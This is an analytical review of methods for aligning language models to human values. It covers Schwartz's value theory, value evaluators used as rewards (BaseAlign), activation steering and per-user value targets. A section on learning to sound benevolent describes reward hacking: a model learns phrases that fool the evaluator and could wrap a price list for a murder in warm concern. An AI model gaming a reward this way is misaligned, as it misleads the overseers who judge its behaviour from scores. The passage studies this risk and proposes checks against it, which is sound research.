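Helpfulness is one of Schwartz's value items, and transparency is close to honesty. The other three have no obvious place among the ten values. More than half of the values Claude expressed were practical or epistemic, such as strategic thinking and logical coherence. The true share may be higher, since the researchers had removed the conversations in which factual accuracy probably mattered most. The high share fits Obi and colleagues' finding that requests for information and knowledge dominate preference data.

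Part of the difference comes from how "value" is defined. Huang and colleagues count any normative consideration that appears to influence a response, so clarity qualifies. They also note that each of Schwartz's values has an equivalent in their list. Schwartz might reply that clarity is a standard for good writing rather than a basic goal in life. But an alignment method has to deal with whatever makes one response better than another, even if psychologists would not call it a value.

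The study covers one family of models, and Claude labelled its own conversations, so it may have been inclined to see the helpfulness it was trained to show. Still, the results suggest that adversarial questions, which make up most of FULCRA, are rare in everyday use. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of conversations, mostly when users wanted harmful or unethical content.

### Would other dimensions lose less?

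Yao and colleagues present Schwartz's theory as one possible choice and say that future work should compare it with others. They mention moral foundations theory as an alternative, whose dimensions are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. These dimensions might show more clearly why a racist joke or a betrayal is wrong. But switching to them would drop hedonism, stimulation and achievement, which supply most of the reasons for the ski trip. They also would not separate the two answers about the burn, since both express care.

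Researchers can also derive dimensions from what models write. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, did this with GPV, which scores short statements extracted from a text. They collected statements from existing model responses and had another model name the values behind them. Merging duplicates and dropping less common values left 123. They then measured these values in 33 models, each under 21 prompts, and used principal component analysis to find groups of values that rise and fall together.

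The five resulting factors were social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Each of the first four is fairly closely related to a value in Schwartz's theory. For example, social responsibility correlates at 0.65 with benevolence, and risk-taking at −0.78 with security. Rationality, which includes objectivity, logic and reliance on evidence, correlates no higher than 0.47 with any of Schwartz's ten values, so it is the best candidate for something they don't cover.

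Ye and colleagues compared their system with Schwartz's by testing how well each system's groupings fit the measured values, how well its scores predicted which of two models was safer, and how harmless and helpful a model became when they used that system in a version of BaseAlign.

| Test | Five factors | Schwartz's four groups | Schwartz's ten values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative fit index (higher is better) | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
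| Root mean square error of approximation (lower is better) | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy in predicting the safer model | 87% ± 9 | 81% ± 15 | 74% ± 16 |
| Harmlessness after training (higher is better) | −1.26 | not tested | −1.40 |
| Helpfulness after training (higher is better) | 2.16 | not tested | 2.13 |

The new system does better on most measures, but the evidence is modest. None of the systems comes close to the comparative fit index of at least 0.90 that researchers usually want, and Schwartz's two versions do slightly better on the other measure of fit. The margins of error for the safety predictions overlap. The comparison also favours the five factors, because Ye and colleagues derived them from the same set of models and dropped values that did not fit neatly. They assigned those values to Schwartz's categories by using a language model to judge how similar the words were.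 Although one of the five factors is rationality, helpfulness improved by only 0.03.

Even this system has no separate entry for accuracy, which it groups under social responsibility with honesty, knowledge, environmental sustainability and 39 other values. A score for that factor could rise because a response became more accurate or because it became more concerned with equality.

Ye and colleagues also report that Schwartz's ten values applied to 93% of a sample of 512 real conversations, while their own 123 values applied to all of them. The sample came from four types of conversation that they expected to involve values, such as describing characters or discussing business strategy. Their method detected an average of 47.6 of the 123 values (39%) in each conversation. This test is so lenient that the 93% figure is weak evidence of how well the ten values describe what happened in a conversation.

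Four axes in Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) come closer to the missing qualities. The company grouped the 3,307 values into 339, then looked for those that tend to appear together in 309,815 conversations with three newer models in 20 languages. Each axis runs between two groups of values:

- Deference or caution: accommodating the user or guarding against harm.
- Warmth or rigour: encouraging the user or stressing accuracy and precision.
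- Depth or brevity: explaining in detail or doing only what the user asked.
- Candour or execution: admitting uncertainty or giving a polished, confident answer.

These axes could describe differences that Schwartz's values miss. For instance, Claude Opus 4.7 leaned toward caution and depth, while Sonnet 4.6 leaned toward warmth and brevity. But together the four axes capture only 15% of the variation in the values that Claude expressed. That is still a good summary for four axes, since four of the 339 values chosen at random would capture about 1% if all the values varied equally and independently. Anthropic did not test Schwartz's ten values, so we don't know how much of the variation they would capture.

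More dimensions would help capture clarity, depth and expressions of doubt, which a reader can see in the text. Accuracy is harder to capture, because the butter answer could cite a study, explain its reasoning and admit some uncertainty, and so score well on rationality, rigour and candour while still being wrong. Any value dimension describes what a response emphasises, so a developer who cares about truth has to check the claims separately.

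### A description is not a cause

Yao and colleagues treat values as the underlying motivation for a response, but their labels cannot establish that motivation. The labels depend on the text, and different processes can produce the same text. A model might tell the student to stay home because its training made it favour family duties, because the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) include valuing tradition, or because the student stressed how much her parents matter to her.

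Repeating a value the user has expressed appears to be common. Huang and colleagues found that when users expressed a value, Claude expressed the same one in 20.1% of cases where it supported them and 1.2% of cases where it strongly resisted. They state that their judgements are based on patterns in the responses, and they make no claims about the model's internal properties.

Researchers have to look inside the model to study causes. Han, Lim and colleagues (*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, 2025) compared the values a model expresses without special instructions, which they call intrinsic, with those it expresses because of a system prompt. They gave models 26,334 real user questions, once with an empty system prompt and once with a prompt to prioritise one of Schwartz's ten values. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the responses by whether they expressed that value.

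As a model processes text, each of its layers produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent what the model has computed so far. For each value, the researchers averaged the activations for the two sets of responses and subtracted one average from the other:

direction = mean activation (value expressed) − mean activation (value not expressed)

Han and colleagues use "value vector" to mean a direction in the model's internal space, with one number for every entry in the activations, rather than the ten-number label discussed so far. Adding this vector to the activations while the model answers makes the model express the corresponding value more strongly. Because the researchers changed the activations and observed the effect, they have causal evidence that labels cannot provide. Directions taken from English text also worked in other languages.

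Each value had two directions, one intrinsic and one prompted, which overlapped only partly. Han and colleagues isolated what was distinctive about one by subtracting the part that lay along the other. In a two-dimensional example, if the intrinsic direction were (3, 1) and the prompted one (1, 3), subtracting the overlap from the intrinsic direction would leave (2.4, −0.8), which is at right angles to (1, 3) and so has no part along it.

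The distinctive intrinsic part made the model's wording more varied. The distinctive prompted part made the model follow instructions more closely, even in unrelated tasks such as translation, and also affected jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get around a model's safety training. Two models could therefore produce responses that both have +1 for benevolence but behave differently under pressure. A developer cannot tell from the label whether a model will stay benevolent when a user instructs it not to.

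Poole and Jahanbakhsh use similar directions to adjust models. They calculate one for each value from short versions of the answer pairs they use for DPO, then add the directions for a person's chosen values while the model writes. *Steering Geometry* (2026) extracts directions with two families of methods and tests whether their arrangement matches Schwartz's circle. The choice of method matters for causal claims, because if two methods find different directions for security, neither is obviously the one the model uses.

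Internal directions still depend on the labels. Han and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini's labels to find theirs, so if GPT-4o-mini mistakes conformity for security, the direction will contain the same mistake. Adding a direction shows that it can change what a model expresses, but does not show that it caused a particular response. To test that, a researcher could remove the direction while the model answers the student again and see whether the model still tells her to stay home.

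## Training a model toward a target: distance between vectors as the reward

A value label describes what a response emphasises, and Yao and colleagues also use it as a training signal in BaseAlign. The developer picks a target vector, and the language model receives a higher reward the closer its response's value vector is to that target. They proposed the idea in a 2023 preprint but did not test it until the published paper of 2024.

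### The algorithm

BaseAlign keeps the machinery of RLHF but replaces the reward model's score:

1. The developer writes the target as ten numbers between −1 and 1, one per basic value.
2. The language model responds to a training prompt.
3. The value evaluator takes the definition of one basic value, the response and the prompt as input, and outputs a number for how far the response supports or opposes that value. It runs ten times, once per value, to produce the response's value vector.
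4. A formula converts the distance between this vector and the target into a reward.
5. As in RLHF, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes responses with higher rewards more likely.

The formula is

reward = −distance(response vector, target vector)

A distance is never negative, so the reward is never above zero. PPO can still learn from it because it compares each reward with what the model usually gets on such a prompt. If the model usually gets −4, a response that gets −2 becomes more likely. PPO also keeps each update small. In Yao and colleagues' settings, there is no extra gain from changing a token's probability by more than about 20% in one update.

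A developer who wants different priorities can change the target and keep the same evaluator, which Yao and colleagues count as a major advantage over RLHF. But each new target still requires retraining the language model. Their training run took five passes through the prompts, at about 12 hours each, on one A100 graphics processor. *Model vs. User* (2026) objects to this kind of fine-tuning because it fixes the value profile at training time.

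### Scoring the hitman question

For their main experiment, Yao and colleagues set the target to 1 for achievement, security, conformity, benevolence and universalism, and to 0 for the other five values. The table applies this target to the two labelled responses about the cost of hitmen. The last column adds an invented case, a curt refusal that expresses no values.

| Basic value | Target | Warning | Price list | Curt refusal |
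|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Security | 1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Conformity | 1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Benevolence | 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Universalism | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The other five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Reward, counting mismatches** | | **−2** | **−4** | **−5** |
| **Reward, adding absolute differences** | | **−2** | **−6** | **−5** |

Yao and colleagues count the mismatches between the vectors, a measure known as Hamming distance. It correctly ranks the warning above the price list. However, it doesn't account for the size of each mismatch, so opposing security is penalized no more than failing to mention it. The price list therefore scores better than the curt refusal, because it matches the target on achievement and the refusal matches on nothing. A model trained on this reward would get a higher reward for quoting prices for a murder than for saying only that it can't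 help.

Adding the absolute differences fixes that ranking, because the price list now loses two points each for security and conformity. But one large miss can still lower the reward as much as two small ones. Suppose a response puts someone in danger but supports the other four target values, so security is its only miss. It would get −2, the same as the warning, and only −1 if we count mismatches. Squaring the differences before adding them would give it −4 and leave the warning at −2. None of these measures accounts for the value circle, so they penalise confusing conformity with its neighbour security as much as confusing it with a distant value.

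Counting mismatches also requires rounding the scores, because the evaluator outputs decimals such as 0.9974, which never exactly equal 1. The paper doesn't describe this step. Ye and colleagues, who reused BaseAlign, report that the original code leaves a value out of the distance if its score is between −0.3 and 0.3.

Under that rule, the warning would lose nothing for not expressing achievement and universalism, so its reward would be 0, a perfect score. The price list would get −2 if the reward counts mismatches, or −4 if it sums absolute differences. The curt refusal would also get 0, because the rule would exclude all ten of its values. The rule would therefore remove the incentive to quote prices instead of refusing, but it would also let a response satisfy any target by expressing no values. Ye and colleagues dropped the rule and say that performance improved.

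### A target of zero is a preference

A developer might set hedonism to 0 because it seems irrelevant to safety. Without the exclusion rule, 0 still counts as a target in the distance, so a response that supports hedonism loses a point even when the user asked about having fun.

For example, with absolute differences, advising the student to stay home for winter break scores −6 and advising her to go to the cabin scores −10. The cabin advice loses three of those ten points for supporting self-direction, stimulation and hedonism, which are the main reasons to go skiing. Neither piece of advice is dangerous, but a target meant for harmlessness still favours the one that sides with her parents.

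The target values cause a similar problem on questions where they don't apply. A plain answer about the size of an army has a vector of zeros and gets a reward of −5. The model could raise that reward by adding a remark about national security or respect for the law, which most users wouldn't want. Such remarks were often appropriate in the experiment because all the training prompts were adversarial.

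A simple remedy is to give each value a weight as well as a target, with a weight of 0 for values that don't count. Developers who combine several goals often use weights already. *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation* (2025) describes methods that train a separate reward model for each preference and add up the weighted scores. If we take a weighted sum of each hitman vector, with a weight of 1 for the five target values and 0 for the rest, the warning scores 3, the curt refusal 0 and the price list −1. This order is sensible, and no response loses points for mentioning fun.

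The weighted sum has its own drawback, because a positive weight always rewards more of a value. A distance can reward moderation. If the target for conformity is 0.5, a response is penalized for deferring too much as well as too little. Yao and colleagues set their five main targets to the top of the scale, so their experiment didn't use this property. Weights also don't determine which values matter for a given question. Poole and Jahanbakhsh decide that separately for each query.

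### The comparison with RLHF

Yao and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model that is very weak by current standards. Before this training, when a user wanted to steal from an employer before quitting, the model called it "a great plan". The researchers trained the value evaluator on 8,000 labelled responses, then ran PPO on 15,328 adversarial prompts.

BaseAlign was compared with two versions of RLHF. Both used BaseAlign's PPO settings and a reward model built on DeBERTa-Large, the same network as the value evaluator. One reward model was trained on harmlessness preferences for the same responses the evaluator was trained on, and the other on five times as much preference data of the same kind.

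The researchers tested harmlessness with 1,523 adversarial prompts and helpfulness with 1,177 ordinary requests. An open-source reward model scored the responses, and the value evaluator measured how close they came to the target. GPT-4 compared responses to 300 prompts, and human judges did the same for 100.

BaseAlign outperformed RLHF with the same data in both the automatic and human evaluations: its model became more harmless and lost less helpfulness. It performed about as well as RLHF with five times the data, and had the best harmlessness results in the automatic evaluation. These results are encouraging given that the reward is crude and the evaluator gets about 13% of its labels wrong.

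This evidence is limited, though, because Yao and colleagues ran each method only once, with a fixed random seed. They acknowledge that RLHF is usually unstable, so a second run might have produced a different gap between the methods, or even a different ranking. The 100 human comparisons also leave a wide margin of error. If judges preferred one method on 60 of 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 70%, without accounting for differences between training runs.

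BaseAlign trained the model to score well on the value evaluator, so higher scores show that PPO worked but are weak evidence of better behaviour. The open-source reward model, GPT-4 and the human judges provide better evidence. However, the open-source reward model belongs to the same DeBERTa family as the evaluator, so the two may make some of the same mistakes.

The instructions for GPT-4 and the human judges, which were that a safe response should also try to add more helpful information, may also have favoured BaseAlign. A warning that explains the law and offers alternatives meets this standard and supports more of the target values than a curt refusal. The preference-trained reward models were trained only on which response was less harmful, whereas BaseAlign's target included achievement to represent basic capability. A fairer baseline would have been trained on helpfulness preferences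 too.

### Values or safety labels?

The choice of target raises the largest doubt. Yao and colleagues first examined which values distinguished safe responses from unsafe ones, then set those values to 1, so the four social values in the target were chosen because they tracked safety. Since security, conformity and benevolence also tend to rise and fall together on adversarial questions, the reward may have worked mostly as a safety score with some noise added.

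BeaverTails labels each response as safe or unsafe, so the researchers could have trained a classifier on those labels and used its output as the reward. If it had done as well as BaseAlign, the improvement would have come from judging each response separately rather than from using Schwartz's ten values. That would still be a useful result, but it would have little to do with his theory.

Judging each response separately might help when both responses in a pair are unsafe. A preference judgement records only that one is better, so the reward model doesn't learn directly that both are unacceptable. A safety label or a value vector can mark both as bad. This could matter a lot on adversarial questions, where a weak model often produces two bad answers.

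### Does BaseAlign need less data?

Yao and colleagues conclude that BaseAlign is more data-efficient because it matched a version of RLHF that had five times the data. That is true if we count responses, but much less clear if we count the work that went into the labels.

The 8,000 responses seem to have come in pairs, so they would supply about 4,000 preference judgements. Five times as many is 20,000. The value evaluator, in contrast, learned from 80,000 numbers, ten for each response:

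| Method | Responses | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 8,000 | about 4,000 preference judgements |
| RLHF with five times the data | 40,000 | about 20,000 preference judgements |
| BaseAlign | 8,000 | 80,000 value scores |

Most of the value scores are zeros, so the table exaggerates BaseAlign's advantage. A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, while ten labels with three options each could carry almost 16. The real figure is far lower because zeros are common and some values are correlated. Still, one value vector can easily carry more information than one preference judgement, so the evaluator probably needs fewer examples.

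A value vector also costs more to make than a preference judgement. Labelling 8,000 responses takes 48,000 GPT-4 calls, at six per response, plus specialist review of the uncertain ones. Whether the total is cheaper than 20,000 preference judgements depends on the price of each. A fair test would give both methods the same budget and compare the trained models.

The labels also came from different sources. BeaverTails' preferences came from human annotators, but most of FULCRA's labels came from GPT-4, a far stronger model than Alpaca-7B. BaseAlign may have benefited from GPT-4's judgement as much as from the format of the labels. To separate the two effects, researchers could ask GPT-4 which response in each pair is less harmful, train a reward model on its answers, and run RLHF again.

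Training a value evaluator may also now take fewer labels. Kim and colleagues describe CLAVE, a later evaluator by members of the same team, whose small scoring model needs fewer than 100 labels per value, or under 1,000 for ten values. If such an evaluator worked equally well as a reward, the case for data efficiency would be much stronger.

### Learning to sound benevolent

PPO reinforces outputs that the evaluator scores highly, even when the score is mistaken. *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, an online essay, argues that a learner will almost certainly exploit any rating error if doing so is no harder than doing the desired task. A rater that scores almost all outputs correctly is therefore not good enough, because training pushes the model toward the outputs that the rater scores wrongly.

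With a value evaluator, this could happen without intention to deceive. Some responses the model tries during training happen to contain phrases such as "your safety matters to me". The evaluator has seen such phrases mostly in kind responses, so it gives these responses a higher benevolence score. PPO then makes the phrases more likely, and they start to appear in responses that aren't kind. The evaluator has had little training on unkind responses that contain these phrases, so its accuracy on ordinary responses is a poor guide to how well it will handle them.

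Suppose the model answered the hitman question by expressing concern for the user, warning that the act is illegal, and then listing the prices anyway. The warm opening might mislead the evaluator into giving +1 for security, conformity and benevolence. Listing the prices would still earn +1 for achievement. Universalism would then be the only value to miss its target, so the reward would be −1, better than the −2 for the honest warning. The target creates this incentive because it rewards a response for completing the task as well as for sounding responsible.

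Yao and colleagues don't report that this happened, and their human evaluation suggests that the trained model was less harmful. But their examples suggest that a stock refusal is enough to get nearly the maximum benevolence score, so showing more care could barely increase the reward. When the trained model refused to help with the insurance scam, it didn't mention the property owner who would have been the victim, yet its benevolence score was almost 1. Its reply to the employee who wanted to steal showed more sympathy and scored slightly lower. These are only two answers to different questions, so they aren't evidence that the model exploited the reward.

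Ordinary reward models have the same weakness. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) searches for texts that these models score unusually high or low, first single tokens and then longer sequences, and finds biases in what they reward. The same search would be a good test of a value evaluator. If a short string of words raised the benevolence score regardless of the prompt, a developer would know before training that the model being trained might learn to use it.

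A value vector helps here because it shows which score rose. If benevolence jumps while the others stay flat, a developer can read those responses first. But once the model has learned to mislead the evaluator, the vector would hide the problem it was supposed to reveal. The developer would see a model that appears to care about people. A second evaluator, trained on different labels and never used as a reward, would help to catch this. Stopping early would also help. Yao and colleagues trained with early stopping switched off, whereas Ye and colleagues stopped once the reward levelled off.

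### Later versions and alternatives

Ye and colleagues came closest to repeating the experiment. They kept Schwartz's ten values and most of the original set-up, but measured distance as the sum of absolute differences, removed the exclusion rule, and used GPV as the evaluator. Harmlessness rose from −1.52 in the original experiment to −1.40, while helpfulness fell from 2.15 to 2.13. Because they changed several things at once, the comparison doesn't show which change helped. It also doesn't show whether another run would have given the same result.

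They also replaced the hand-picked target with one learned from about 16,000 preference judgements. For each value, they looked for the number closest to the scores of preferred responses and furthest from the scores of rejected ones:

target = the x that minimises Σ ( |x − v(preferred)| − |x − v(rejected)| )

Here v is a response's score for the value, and the sum runs over all the pairs. The learned target matches Yao and colleagues' target on security, conformity, benevolence and universalism, all set to 1 in both. But it sets hedonism to 1 instead of 0, and achievement to 0 instead of 1. Ye and colleagues consider this a close match, although two of the ten values differ by half the scale.

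The formula may explain the odd result for hedonism. Suppose 10% of preferred responses and 9% of rejected ones support hedonism, and all the others are neutral. The average for each pair is then −0.01 if x is 1 and +0.01 if x is 0, so a difference of one percentage point is enough for the formula to choose 1, the top of the scale. The method can detect which way preferences lean but not how much people care, so a developer who trusted the target would reward hedonism as strongly as security.

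Dropping achievement does help with the hitman question. Under the learned target, the warning scores −2.2 and the price list −8.2, a wider gap than before, because completing the task no longer raises the price list's score.

Yao and colleagues suggest trying DPO instead of PPO. A developer could generate two responses to each prompt, measure each one's distance from the target, and treat the closer one as preferred. This would simplify training, but DPO would use only which response was closer, so a gap of four points would count the same as a gap of one.

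Training may also be possible without an evaluator. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) fine-tunes models on 594 short descriptions of how someone might endorse or act on one of Schwartz's values. It then gives them new survey questions and separate tests of behaviour, because a model could learn to give the right survey answers without acting differently.

Some values may not need training. *Do LLMs Have Values?* compared prompting, step-by-step reasoning, fine-tuning on examples, and DPO as ways to shift the ten values in two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each value, it recommended the least resource-intensive method that produced a large enough shift. A prompt was enough for six values in Llama and seven in Qwen. Power needed training in both models, and the study classed Qwen's tradition score as changeable only through pre-training. These results come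 from survey items, so they may not hold for free-form advice, but they suggest trying a prompt before running PPO for days.

Other researchers also use several scores but measure different things with them. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on separate preference datasets for helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty. These dimensions cover some of what a value vector misses, but they can't represent a choice between security and independence.

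*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained for safety, accuracy, instruction-following and helpfulness with several kinds of reward. Its developers used automatic checks where they could, rubrics applied by a judge model, and reward models calibrated to human judgements. They kept training runs short and had people evaluate the model regularly, partly to check whether it had learned to exploit the reward. Distance from a value target could be added to these rewards. The automatic checks could then catch some of the factual errors that the value vector misses, and the human evaluations could catch a model that only sounds benevolent.

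## Setting the target for a country, a person or a question

BaseAlign's value evaluator works with any target vector, so a developer could adapt a model to a country or to one person without collecting new labels. With preference judgements, the developer would need new annotators who shared that country's or person's priorities.

### Three national targets

Yao and colleagues tested this with targets for three countries. They took 37,611 portrait questionnaires from the European Social Survey, with answers from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very like me"). They rescaled the answers to run from −1 to 1 and averaged them across each country's respondents. On this scale, an average answer of 3.5 becomes 0 and an average of 5 becomes 0.6.

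They then trained Alpaca-7B toward each target. The last row of the table is a separate calculation for comparison.

| | UK | France | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Stimulation | 0.13 | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| Hedonism | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Achievement | 0.00 | −0.17 | 0.13 |
| Power | −0.24 | −0.32 | −0.11 |
| Security | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Conformity | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
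| Tradition | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Benevolence | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Universalism | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| **Distance before training** | **3.298** | **3.384** | **3.169** |
| **Distance after training** | **2.243** | **2.519** | **2.408** |
| **Distance of a response that expresses no values** | **3.045** | **3.166** | **3.083** |

The last row assumes that the distance is the sum of the absolute differences. The paper names Hamming distance, but counting mismatches would give 10 for nearly every response, because a label of −1, 0 or 1 never equals a target such as 0.48. Under this assumption, Alpaca started further from all three targets than a model that never expressed values would be. About a quarter of the improvement for the UK and France, and a ninth for the Netherlands, only brought it level with such a model. The rest is more impressive, because the model had to express values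 that people in those countries hold.

The distances are also hard to interpret for single responses. With labels of −1, 0 and 1, the response closest to the UK target supports only benevolence and universalism, at a distance of 2.56. The trained model's distance is lower, at 2.243. Either the evaluator's decimal scores allowed a smaller distance, or the researchers averaged the model's scores over many responses before measuring it. If they averaged first, the model could match the British average even if none of its individual answers resembled it.

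The French and Dutch targets are only 1.24 apart, about half the distance remaining between each trained model and its own target. The falling distances therefore don't show that the "French" model was closer to the French target than to the Dutch one. Measuring each model against all three targets would show whether it was. The best evidence that the choice of country mattered is the order of security and self-direction. French respondents put security slightly higher, while Dutch respondents put self-direction well ahead. Yao and colleagues report that the trained models ranked the two values in the same order as their targets, and that security rose much less under the Dutch target.

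They also tried two targets that each focused on a single value. The distance roughly halved for security, from 1.001 to 0.512, but fell only slightly for benevolence, from 0.832 to 0.794. They ran each experiment only once, so the small change for benevolence could be noise.

### Why an average suits few responses

A national average describes how strongly people hold ten values across their whole lives, but BaseAlign uses it as the ideal for every response. Someone who rates benevolence at 5 out of 6 doesn't want a moderate amount of benevolence in a recipe or a tax calculation. Her priorities matter when a question forces a choice between values, and then she probably wants a clear answer.

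In the example of the student's winter break, the advice to stay home is 5.91 from the UK target and the advice to go to the cabin is 6.62, while an answer that expressed no values would be only 3.05 away. Training toward the British average would therefore favour an answer that avoided her dilemma, because taking either side means expressing some values more strongly than the average person holds them.

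Zero also means that a value has no connection with the text when it is a response's score, but in the survey it means that people on average placed themselves midway between resembling and not resembling the portrait. British respondents score almost exactly 0 for achievement, which does not imply that they want a chatbot to avoid the subject.

Some of the differences between countries may come from how people use rating scales. Yao and colleagues don't mention correcting for this by comparing each score with the same person's other scores. The Dutch target averages 0.29 over all ten values and the French one 0.21, so Dutch respondents gave higher ratings in general. This could explain part of the gap on achievement, but not most of it.

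An average can describe a population without suiting anyone in it. If half of a country rated tradition at 1 and the other half at −1, the target would be 0. Poole and Jahanbakhsh object to group targets because treating a group as uniform risks stereotyping its members. Their experiment supports this objection, since telling a model a person's age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation brought its advice almost no closer to that person's values.

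### Choosing values for each question

Poole and Jahanbakhsh propose choosing a new target for each person and question. They start from the person's profile on Schwartz's 19 refined values, in which a positive score means that a value matters more to her than most. A language model then rates each value's relevance to the question as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the method multiplies the two numbers:

score for this question = person's score × relevance

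The two values with the highest products become the target. Questions that involve no values, such as requests for facts, get no steering.

Here is how this might work for the student, with invented scores for four of the values:

| Value | Her score | Relevance to the question | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | +1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Stimulation | +0.9 | 1 | +0.9 |
| Caring | +0.6 | 1 | +0.6 |
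| Tradition | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

Achievement is her highest priority, but it has nothing to do with the holiday, so the method selects stimulation and caring. The prompt also lists, as lower priorities, up to two relevant values on which she scores below her own average. Here, the only one is tradition. A model that followed these instructions might recommend the cabin and suggest making the first week at home special for her parents. If another student scored −0.5 on stimulation and +1.1 on tradition, the method would select caring and tradition, and the model would probably advise staying home.

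This solves the main problem with a fixed target, because a value counts only when the question raises it. It also allows a clear answer, since the model doesn't have to express an average amount of every value. But the formula could go wrong if a question raised only values that the person ranks low. The relevant values would then all have negative products, and the irrelevant ones would rank highest because their products are 0. Poole and Jahanbakhsh don't say whether their software excludes such cases.

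The relevance ratings are the same for everyone, although readers differ about which values a text expresses. One student may think a question about her holiday involves tradition, while another sees only a scheduling problem. Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge this and suggest personalising relevance as well. That would probably require asking people more questions, since a value profile records how important a value is to someone, not when they think it applies.

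### Scenarios in which values conflict

To test the method, Poole and Jahanbakhsh needed questions on which people with different values would want different advice. They chose pairs of values from different higher-order groups, such as achievement and caring, and had GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini write first-person dilemmas around them. Each dilemma ends with an open question about what matters most, followed by two short answers, each expressing one of the values. GPT-5, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini then checked that the values conflicted and that both answers were defensible, so GPT-5 was partly checking its own work. The final set has 1,501 dilemmas covering 132 pairs of values.

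In one of them, the writer has won a funded six-month residency to produce a series on street vendors. But three older neighbours rely on the writer for medicine deliveries, and a sister with newborn twins needs help at night.

The researchers based the user profiles on 152 of the 959 Americans who had filled in the questionnaire. They selected eight people for each value that could be someone's highest priority, choosing people who differed from one another as much as possible. This is a good way to test a wide range of priorities, but it overrepresents unusual profiles, so the average result doesn't describe typical users.

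Dilemmas like these are also rare in chatbot use. Among 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, the researchers found 92 that sought personal advice, and 23 of those involved a conflict between values. Such conflicts are probably more common than this, since the researchers didn't count those that emerged later in a conversation or in other kinds of task, but most users would still seldom notice a personal target.

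### Turning value labels back into preference pairs

The simplest way to apply the target is to put the selected values and their definitions in the prompt. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also tried DPO and activation steering, which adds a direction for each value to the model's internal activations.

For DPO, they trained one adapter for each of the 19 values. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a model without changing the original ones. If only one of two answers to a dilemma strongly expressed caring, it became the "preferred" response for the caring adapter. The other answer could be preferred for the achievement adapter. The same two answers can therefore form opposite preference pairs for different values, and nobody has to decide which answer is better overall.

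Each adapter learned from about 137 pairs. These examples were short, so at first the trained models gave very brief answers that ignored the trade-offs. The researchers then had GPT-4o expand the examples into full advice. When answering, the system combines the adapters for the two selected values, so 19 adapters cover all 171 pairs of values, whereas BaseAlign needs a new training run for every target.

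As with any DPO pairs, this conversion discards the size of the difference between the two answers. It also can't separate caring from whatever else the preferred answers share. If caring answers usually recommend the cautious option, the adapter may learn caution too.

### How closely the advice matched the profile

The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B 132 new dilemmas, each with all 152 profiles. GPT-4o-mini rated from 1 to 6 how strongly each answer expressed each value. The researchers used rank correlation to compare these ratings with the person's priorities, counting only the values relevant to the dilemma. GPT-4o rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer's reasoning supported its recommendation.

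| Method | Rank correlation with the profile | Logical quality |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 3.995 |
| Demographic details in the prompt | 0.133 | 3.953 |
| Full value profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.637 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.811 |
| Activation steering alone | 0.336 | 3.460 |
| Activation steering and selected values | 0.478 | 3.163 |
| DPO adapters alone | 0.377 | 3.699 |
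| DPO adapters and selected values | 0.522 | 3.410 |

Putting a few selected values in the prompt worked better than supplying the whole profile, and harmed the reasoning less. Poole and Jahanbakhsh attribute this to the focus on values that matter for the question. However, when they removed the list of lower-priority values from the prompt, the correlation fell from 0.363 to 0.295 on a smaller set of answers, about the same as for the full profile. Apparently the prompt had to include the competing values to rank lower as well as the two most important ones.

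Training adapters with DPO raised the correlation further, by an amount that depended on the model. With Qwen3-8B, putting selected values in the prompt gave a correlation of 0.541, and the adapters added only 0.052. The researchers couldn't modify the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but putting selected values in its prompt raised the correlation to 0.354, from 0.064 without personalisation. A developer whose model follows instructions well may have little reason to train adapters.

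Poole and Jahanbakhsh conclude that self-enhancement values were the hardest to steer toward. But the best personalisation method improved the correlation more for people who cared most about dominance over others (from −0.04 to 0.41, a gain of 0.45) than for people who cared most about protecting nature (from 0.24 to 0.61, a gain of 0.37). The model did respond to the first group's priorities, but its advice remained further from them because its default advice had been further away. Poole and Jahanbakhsh attribute that starting point to the model's prosocial and cautious tendencies.

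### What human readers noticed

For these results, GPT models wrote the dilemmas, labelled the training pairs and rated the answers, so the adapters may have learned to express values in ways that GPT-4o-mini detects but people don't. Poole and Jahanbakhsh therefore had 51 people rate the values in 510 answers, half from the ordinary model and half from the model with selected values in its prompt.

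People's ratings of the targeted values rose from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale, a gain of 0.19 before rounding. Ratings of other values hardly changed, which suggests that the prompt mainly affected the values it targeted. But the effect is small enough that many users might not notice it. Individual human ratings correlated at 0.48 with the model's, which is moderate agreement on a task where people often disagree.

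No one in the study rated the values in answers from the DPO adapters, so the best result in the table has no direct human check. The researchers left the adapters out so that changes in style wouldn't affect the ratings, but this leaves open whether people would see the extra improvement.

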